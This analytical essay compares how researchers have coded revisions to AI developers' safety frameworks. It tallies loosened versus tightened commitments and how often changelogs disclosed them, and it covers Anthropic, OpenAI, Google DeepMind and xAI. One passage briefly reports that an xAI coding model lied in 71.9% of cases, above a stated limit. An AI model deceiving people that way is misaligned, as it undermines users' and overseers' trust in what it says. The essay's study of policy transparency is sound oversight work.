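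Counted by sentence, the change to the definition of "highly capable" becomes three loosenings, because Anthropic replaced the general test and the doubling test and deleted its hope of developing other measures. This triples the weight of the change that a careful coder might call neutral. The total also depends on how the coder treats explanations. The new threshold has a second sentence and a three-sentence footnote, and counting those as additions would raise the total from nine changes to thirteen.

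The share of loosenings varies even more than the number of changes.

| Coding rule | Additions left out | Additions counted as tightenings |
|---|---|---|
| By commitment, Zhu's rules | 100% (4 of 4) | 80% (4 of 5) |
| By sentence | 100% (6 of 6) | 67% (6 of 9) |
| Mixed changes counted as tightenings | 50% (2 of 4) | 40% (2 of 5) |

In a revision with so few changes, reclassifying one can move the share by 20 points or more, so the table of old and new wordings is more useful than any percentage.

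The magnitude scores are the least satisfactory result. The statement on pausing gets the highest score because it is new and applies to every model, although it binds Anthropic less than anything else in the table. The AI research threshold scores only 1 because it modifies an existing rule for the most capable models, yet it helps determine when external review is mandatory and when Anthropic must delay development. Two further rules would help. A statement that leaves the developer free to do nothing shouldn't count as a new instrument, and a change to a definition should be scored by the most important duty that depends on it.

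## Published analyses of framework revisions and the schemes they used

Outside readers have compared versions of safety frameworks in two ways. Stelling and colleagues, as well as Zhu, applied fixed criteria or labels to whole documents. Others read the old and new texts and noted the differences they thought important.

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* covers Anthropic's October 2024 revision and quotes old and new passages side by side. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the main changes in the February 2026 revision and gives reasons to welcome or regret them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, on its Watchtower site. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of Watchtower's cases.

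| Analysis | Unit | Labels | Coverage | Reliability check | Released data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 65 weighted criteria | Scores from 0% to 100% | Twelve frameworks, two of them before and after a revision | Two more researchers reviewed every score; no agreement figure | Current scores with quotations and reasons |
| Zhu | Commitment | Six outcomes and four announcement codes | Twelve revisions by seven developers | Repeat coding by language models | Texts, codebook, coding sheet and scripts |
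| *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* | Passage chosen by the author | None | One revision | None, though readers disputed points in the comments | Quoted passages |
| Williams and Freund | Theme | None | One revision | None | None |
| Gallagher | Incident or policy change | Evading, ignoring or changing the rules | Four companies | None | Links to Watchtower entries |

### Rescoring frameworks after a revision

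xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them in 2025. The team rescored the affected criteria and listed seven changes that had lowered a score.

| Developer | Change | Criteria on which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Dropped external red-team testing of safeguards | Outside verification of safeguards; outside replication of safeguard tests; external auditors |
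| xAI | Replaced "would" with "may" and added other discretionary wording | Outside verification of safeguards; external auditors; escalation procedures; information sharing |
| Google DeepMind | Replaced the list of monitoring sources with "post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of whether mitigations still work |
| Google DeepMind | Made updates to safety cases discretionary | Monitoring of whether mitigations still work |
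| Google DeepMind | Defined its capability thresholds less precisely | Threshold definitions; risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind | Allowed itself to weigh its models' risks against competitors' | Risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind | Replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" | Advice and challenge |

Google DeepMind removed the "2x" figure from its threshold for AI research and made other thresholds less precise too. Its threshold for weapons had mentioned "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent", and now refers to "uplift in reference scenarios". The company also merged two cyberattack thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, into one shared definition.

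Stelling and colleagues don't give the scores from before the revisions, so readers can see which scores fell but not by how much. Readers also can't get the earlier scores from the 2024 ratings by SaferAI, the team's organisation, because those covered all of a company's public documents and not only its framework. Readers can learn little about change from a rubric's scores after a revision. For example, Google DeepMind still received 50% for monitoring its mitigations, and the quotation supporting that score is the weakened clause on safety cases.

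The list of seven changes also contains only loosenings. In the same two revisions, Zhu found 34 loosenings, 17 tightenings and 15 new commitments. Stelling and colleagues set out to explain falling scores, so they had no reason to list the other changes, but their list is not a summary of either revision.

The paper's footnotes describe two more provisions that were lost in revision. xAI's February 2025 draft had specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the August 2025 version. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk. No developer now scores above 10% on looking for unknown risks.

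Stelling and colleagues conclude that some developers weakened their commitments "without clear justification". They add that a developer may have changed a commitment because it learned the original was badly designed, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from a simple weakening unless the developer explains the change.

### Direction of change in twelve revisions

Zhu's results cover every change he judged material. In the table, "loosened" includes removed or relocated commitments, and the share of loosenings excludes additions. The last two columns show how many changes, including additions, a reader could not have learned about from the developer's account.

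| Revision | Loosened | Tightened | Added | Share of loosenings | Not identified (strict) | Not identified (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 71% or 74% | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% | 48% | 11% |
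| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | no account | no account |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63% | no account | no account |
| xAI August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25% | no account | no account |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% | no account | no account |
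| **All twelve** | **230** | **77** | **173** | **75%** | **64%** | **30%** |

Google DeepMind's first row has two percentages because Zhu's tables differ by one change. His main table has 17 loosenings and 7 tightenings, for a total of 24, but a later table gives the total as 23. His overall figure of 230 loosenings out of 306 changes uses the smaller total. With the extra tightening, it would be 230 out of 307, which is still 75%.

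Loosenings outnumbered tightenings in nine of the twelve revisions. Loosenings made up 94% of OpenAI's changes to existing commitments, 88% of Anthropic's, 73% of Naver's, 69% of Microsoft's, 65% of xAI's, 59% of Google DeepMind's and 46% of Meta's. Anthropic made 103 of the 230 loosenings, but without its two revisions the overall share would still be 67%. Google DeepMind mostly loosened its framework in September 2025 but mostly tightened it seven months later.

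Governance had the most changes, with 86, followed by thresholds and mitigations with 69 each. Zhu writes that developers repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds.

The 75% depends on counting mixed changes as loosenings and leaving out additions. It also calls for caution because ten of the eleven examples Zhu used to anchor the coding are loosenings and the other is neutral. A coder who learns from them could come to expect loosenings, so anyone who reuses the codebook should add examples of tightened clauses. Six of the examples also appear in the lists of Stelling and colleagues, so the two studies agree about those clauses partly because Zhu started from the earlier paper, though he checked each one against the original documents.

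### How much developers told their readers

For each material change, Zhu asked what someone who had read only the developer's own account of the revision would have learned.

| Label | What the reader would learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | This commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta's log gives the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partially announced | The commitment, or the group it belongs to, changed, but not how | Google DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions |
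| Silent | Nothing that would lead the reader to the change | OpenAI's log omits the new exemption for models derived from less capable ones |
| No account | The developer published nothing about the revision | All four xAI revisions |

In the eight revisions with an account of the changes, developers announced 140 of the 392 changes, partially announced 134 and omitted 118. The strict figure for unidentified changes, 64% (Zhu's 95% confidence interval is 59% to 69%), includes both partially announced and omitted changes. The lenient figure, 30% (26% to 35%), includes only omitted changes.

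The two figures are answers to different questions, so neither is the correct one. A journalist who only needs to know where to look in the new document could use a partial announcement, but someone who relies on a particular promise couldn't tell from it whether the developer had strengthened or weakened that promise.

On the strict reading, OpenAI left the smallest share of its changes unidentified, at 57%. The figure was 62% for Anthropic over its two revisions, 63% for Google DeepMind, 67% for Meta, 71% for Naver and 86% for Microsoft. Naver's figure falls to 25% on the lenient reading because its press release and introduction mentioned most of the subjects that had changed. Microsoft's is still the highest, at 62%.

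These percentages leave out Anthropic's five redlined revisions and all of xAI's 88 material changes, for which xAI published no account. Counting xAI's changes as silent would raise the overall figures to 71% and 43%.

Zhu's rules are fairly generous to developers when an account describes a group of changes. Every change in the group counts as announced if the reader could find the group's commitments in the document and the account gives the right direction for the group. Vague lines such as "key improvements include refined processes" don't count. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had promised to delete a model's weights in certain circumstances. It dropped that promise from version 3.0 and wrote in its announcement that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu first labelled this change partially announced, then announced. The original label seems better, because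 few readers would have guessed from the announcement that Anthropic had dropped this promise.

On the strict reading, 78% of changes to governance went unidentified, the highest share for any type of change. The lowest share was 46%, for changes to which capabilities a developer evaluates.

Developers who wrote prose accounts left 70% of their changes unidentified, compared with 61% for those who published itemised lists. Zhu recalculated this gap for all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight accounts as prose. In 13% of them, the gap was at least as large as the one observed, so it could easily be due to chance.

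He puts more weight on the number of items in an account. Accounts with more items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation with length in words was only −0.24. But with only eight accounts, a correlation of −0.58 is weak evidence, and it shrinks to −0.13 if the number of items is divided by the number of changes. Longer lists plausibly help readers, but these data don't establish it.

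California's law doesn't seem to have led developers to identify more of their changes so far. They left 60% of changes unidentified in the three revisions completed before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% in the five completed afterward. But the later group includes different companies, so the comparison can't show what they would have published without the law.

### Whether developers announce tightenings more readily

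Zhu found some evidence that developers say less about the promises they weaken than about the ones they strengthen, as they would if they wanted to look responsible. On the strict reading, 70% of loosenings were unidentified, compared with 52% of tightenings. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33% and 30%. The full breakdown, calculated from his counts, shows why the gap narrows.

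| | Loosenings (187) | Tightenings (54) | Additions (151) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30% | 48% | 38% |
| Partially announced | 37% | 22% | 35% |
| Silent | 33% | 30% | 27% |

When developers loosened a commitment, they mentioned its subject about as often as when they tightened one, but they were less likely to make the direction of the change clear. Microsoft's line about "adjusting" how often it discusses its framework is typical.

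Much of the 18-point gap between the shares of loosenings and tightenings that went unidentified comes from Google DeepMind. In its two accounts, the company properly identified 11 of its 17 tightenings but none of its 23 loosenings. For the other five developers together, 65% of loosenings and 59% of tightenings were unidentified, a gap of six points.

Zhu reports a p-value of 0.022 for the overall gap, but the test treats the 241 changes as independent, and many of them come from the same revision and the same account. He rejects this kind of test as too optimistic when he compares prose with itemised accounts, and the same objection applies here. His better evidence is that the gap has the same sign in seven of the eight revisions. If each revision were equally likely to lean either way, at least seven would lean the same way about 7% of the time. In four of the seven, the developer had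 also tightened four commitments or fewer. For Anthropic's version 3.0, the comparison is between 77% of 56 loosenings and 75% of four tightenings.

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Staff in a large organisation each see only part of what it does, so the people who write a changelog record the changes they intended and overlook others. This would explain why accounts have gaps, but not why they leave out more changes in one direction than the other. The second, from work by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, is that organisations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do. Zhu thinks the difference between loosenings and tightenings fits the second explanation, though he doesn't claim that anyone hid changes on purpose.

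Developers failed to identify 62% of the commitments they added. A company has little reason to hide new commitments, so this is evidence against deliberate concealment. Incomplete reporting could explain most of the results, and the main exception is Google DeepMind's accounts of its changes.

### Changes missing from OpenAI's 2025 log

OpenAI's April 2025 change log covered the revision's most controversial change, the clause on competitors' safeguards. But Zhu found that the log's twelve items omitted ten of the revision's 42 material changes. The omitted changes include the weaker promise on outside research and government access, and the new footnote on models distilled or fine-tuned from less capable ones.

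Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed something similar within a day without a codebook. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that he criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he was happy overall that it had updated the framework. He was probably referring to the same footnote, although it covers safety measures more generally, not just tests.

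Adler's expertise let him find an important change quickly. Zhu used a slower method and found that this change was one of ten, and that OpenAI had mentioned the subject of 14 others without clearly saying what had changed.

Goldman and Kahn's headline was about persuasion. OpenAI would stop assessing before release whether its models could manipulate people on a large scale, and would instead address the risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Some experts they interviewed thought OpenAI was downgrading a serious danger, but one researcher thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Without settling this dispute, a coder could record that the framework's scope narrowed and note that some restrictions are now in another document.

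### Two verdicts on Anthropic's 2024 revision

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a co-author of the study by Stelling and colleagues, judged version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy to be weaker and vaguer than version 1.0. Stein-Perlman checked that judgment part by part in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

| Part of the policy | Weaker? |
|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | Yes, the threshold is much higher |
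| Threshold for weapons | Not really |
| Safeguards for released models | Yes, though the changes don't feel huge |
| Security | No |

He agreed that the policy had become vaguer. Version 1.0 set a threshold of 50% success on tasks related to autonomous replication. Under version 2.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher or greatly speed up AI progress. Anthropic still quantified the second condition, as roughly a thousandfold gain in effective compute over one year. But Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic can't measure effective compute directly, so this number is harder to check than a score on a set of tasks.

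Stein-Perlman also found a gap that a quick comparison of the numbers would miss. Anthropic had lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. But under the new text, the company would only "routinely" check whether six months had passed. If it checked after five and a half months and again after seven and a half, more than six months would pass between assessments. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy meant at least every six months. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was the intention but still wanted it written into the policy.

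The comments served as informal adjudication. One reader argued that the new security standard was more specific than the old one about which attackers Anthropic had to defend against. Stein-Perlman came to agree with another that it would be wasteful for Anthropic to commit in advance to particular safeguards. He also withdrew a criticism after readers showed he had misread the old policy. Anyone can follow this process, but it depends on who happens to comment and which passages interest them.

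Zhu counted 47 loosenings, 10 tightenings and 22 additions in the same revision, which supports describing it as "weaker" overall. His leading example, Anthropic's original promise to pause, is less well supported. He matched it with a passage on interim measures in version 2.0 and labelled the change silent, but Anthropic had said in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

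If Zhu's match is right, the announcement was misleading. But Williams and Freund write that the commitment to pause continued in versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and version 2.2 did contain a promise to pause training. A coder who linked the old promise to both later passages would not conclude that the pause had disappeared in 2024, but might still call the change a loosening because Anthropic could now use interim measures instead of stopping deployment.

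### Accounts of Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 revision attracted the most commentary, so it is the best case for comparing coding with expert reading. The table lists five changes that Zhu quotes in full and shows whether other readers noticed them.

| Change | Zhu's label for Anthropic's account | Williams and Freund | Gallagher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause promise replaced with a conditional delay | Announced | Discussed at length | Discussed |
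| Promise to delete model weights removed | Announced, as part of a group | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Fourfold-compute trigger for assessments dropped | Partially announced | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| List of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards removed | Silent | Mentioned only for cyber operations | Not mentioned |
| Plans for security audits moved to a companion document | Silent | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

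The change to the pause drew much more attention than the other changes. One of Williams and Freund's main reassurances is that Anthropic hasn't lowered any of its existing mitigations. That may be true of the protections themselves, but in one of the less noticed changes, Anthropic stopped promising in its main policy to plan audits of its security programme.

Coding also helps prevent improvements from being overlooked. Three weeks after the revision, Williams and Freund updated their article to say more about an addition they consider valuable, Anthropic's new promise to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. A coder who searches the later version for additions should find such a promise the first time.

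Williams and Freund make many points that no label captures. They point out that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks from its policy without giving a reason. They also consider it a real advance that the Risk Reports cover internal models, which can be dangerous before release. Zhu's sheet has 26 additions for this revision, but the total doesn't show whether they include a regular public assessment of risk or are all minor procedures.

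Williams and Freund also changed their minds after reading closely. Their first reaction was "rather negative", but they became more positive after weighing the Risk Reports and the Roadmap against the lost commitments. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. A codebook cannot record either judgement, but someone could later code other developers' revisions to see whether that worry was justified.

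The studies judge Anthropic's openness differently. Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 as evidence that a developer can revise its framework transparently, because Anthropic published extensive reasons for dropping the pause. Zhu finds that, on the strict reading, Anthropic did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes. Both are right, because a company can explain a decision at length without listing every change that follows from it. Anthropic's announcement mostly discusses "the thinking behind the changes", which is how the company introduced it.

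Gallagher also examines Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published just before California's law took effect. She argues that this left Anthropic with a detailed main policy that isn't legally binding and a binding framework that is vague. For example, the provisions on security audits lost detail when they moved from the main policy to the framework.

Most of Gallagher's cases concern conduct, which a comparison of texts can't capture. xAI adopted its 50% limit on lying in August 2025. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model for coding. Zhu's labels record only the limit's replacement in June 2026. Gallagher's account suggests that the limit constrained the company very little while it was in force.

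The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex could affect how coders label future changes to the company's framework. OpenAI classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and Gallagher reads the framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such models. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also act autonomously for long periods. Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz examined the clause and found no ambiguity. If OpenAI writes its interpretation into the next version, a coder who accepts that interpretation will label the change neutral, and one who agrees with Adler and Mowshowitz will label it a loosening.
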